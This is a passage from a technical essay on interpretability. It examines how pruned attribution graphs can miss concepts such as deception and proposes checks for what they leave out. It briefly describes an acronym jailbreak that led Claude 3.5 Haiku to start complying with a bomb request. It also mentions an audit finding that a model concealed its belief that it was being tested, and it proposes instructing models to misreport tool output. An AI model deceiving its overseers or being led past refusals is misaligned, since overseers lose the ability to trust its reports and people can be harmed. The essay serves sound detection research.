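1. The website Neuronpedia generates a pruned graph.
2. The user keeps the features with the most influence, up to a chosen share of the total. This was 60–80% in Birardi's tests, and another version of the pipeline uses 95% by default.
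3. A language model suggests concepts related to the prompt and writes short test prompts about them. The software measures how the selected features respond.
4. Fixed rules sort the features into groups and name them.

The software measures only the features selected in the second step, so later steps can't recover anything that pruning or selection removed. A 95% threshold applies to the influence that remains after pruning, so if the pruned graph contains 80% of the original influence, keeping 95% of that leaves 76% of the original.

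Measuring every feature would take much longer. Testing 40 features on five prompts takes 10–15 minutes on one graphics processor, so at the same rate 600 features would take about three hours.

The naming rules cause further omissions. Most names come from words in the prompts, such as the word on which a feature is most active. A feature for hiding a mistake might therefore be named after an ordinary word nearby, and no group would be called "deception" unless the prompts or suggested concepts included that word. The software also discards features that respond inconsistently across the test prompts, typically 5–10% of those selected.

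The pipeline itself can cause groups to be missing. When Birardi analysed a French prompt with English test prompts, the software found no valid groups. The results improved after Birardi added French test prompts and adjusted the list of excluded words. The groups were missing because of the English prompts and word lists, so their absence wasn't evidence that the model lacked the concepts.

Birardi describes the output as 30–50 labelled groups in place of more than 600 features, though this range may count features rather than groups, since one of the examples has only 39 features in total. Across five prompts, the average replacement score fell from 0.70 for the full graph to 0.54 for the selected part. Birardi attributes the drop to greater abstraction rather than a loss of explanatory power. That is reasonable for a quick overview, but 46% of the influence reaches the output by routes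 the simplified graph doesn't explain, which is a concern for anyone checking for a hidden motive.

### Which claims the usual defence covers

People usually defend attribution graphs by saying that researchers use them only to form hypotheses, which they then test. This defence works well for claims such as "feature A activates feature B", because an experiment has a good chance of disproving such a claim if it is false.

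Researchers usually read an attribution graph and then test the paths it shows. This doesn't test the claim that nothing else contributed, because a missing node gives them no path to test. They can test an absence only if they turn it into a prediction, for example that suppressing every known deception feature would leave the model's answer unchanged.

Anthropic researchers made attribution graphs for a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out the word "bomb" from initials. The model wrote the word and began to comply with the request before refusing. The graphs for the first words after "bomb" showed no strong path towards refusing, but the researchers couldn't tell from them why there wasn't one.

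The researchers therefore looked at features outside the graph. Two features related to harmful requests were only weakly active on the word "bomb". They suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the user's request for instructions. When they strongly activated a feature for requests to make a bomb, the model could refuse immediately, but only if they let attention change. If they had kept attention fixed, as it is in the graph, they would have wrongly rejected this explanation.

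### Checking what the graph leaves out

The easiest check is to vary the pruning threshold, which takes almost no computation because the influence scores already exist. The researcher can report the lowest threshold at which a node for the concept appears. In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% adds 181 nodes, few enough to inspect individually. For a long prompt, the researcher should also report how many active features the software never traced.

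The next check is to patch some of the discarded features exactly. Testing all 181 in the acronym graph would take 181 forward passes. In a larger graph, a researcher can test a random sample, perhaps drawn from every range of scores as in Guided-AP. If none of 300 random features changes the answer, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discarded features would change it alone. In a graph with 5,000 discarded features, that could still be about 50 features.

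A random sample is therefore not enough to rule out a particular motive. A better test is to search all the active features, including the discarded ones, for any related to the concept, and then suppress those features separately and together while letting attention change. Suppressing them together takes only one extra pass and can reveal effects that separate tests miss when the features are redundant. An adversarial search over combinations would be stricter but slower.

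Other methods can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A concept that appears in a description but not in the graph is worth testing.

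A researcher can also trace the concept itself. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds attribution graphs for the score of a linear probe instead of an output token. A linear probe is a simple detector trained to recognise a concept from the residual stream. If a deception probe has a high score just before the false answer, the graph shows which features contributed to that score. This can reveal that the model represents the concept, but a researcher still has to intervene to find out whether the representation affects the answer.

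Published graphs should also include the total size of the discarded direct contributions next to the answer's lead, so readers can see whether pruning could have removed a decisive input. They should list the contributions of error nodes separately, because changing the threshold won't explain them.

None of these checks estimates $q$, the chance that the graph would have shown the concept if it mattered. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. For a missing deception node, the obvious alternative is that deception mattered but the graph omitted it.

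One way to estimate $q$, the probability that the graph contains a deception node when the model is being deceptive, is to instruct the same model to misreport a tool's output on 20 similar problems and count how many of the graphs contain such a node. If 18 do, $q$ is about 0.9, and a missing node would lower a 10% probability of deception to about 1%. If only four do, $q$ is about 0.2, and the probability would fall only to about 8%. Deception on instruction may be easier to detect than deception the model starts on its own, so the true $q$ could be lower than this test suggests.
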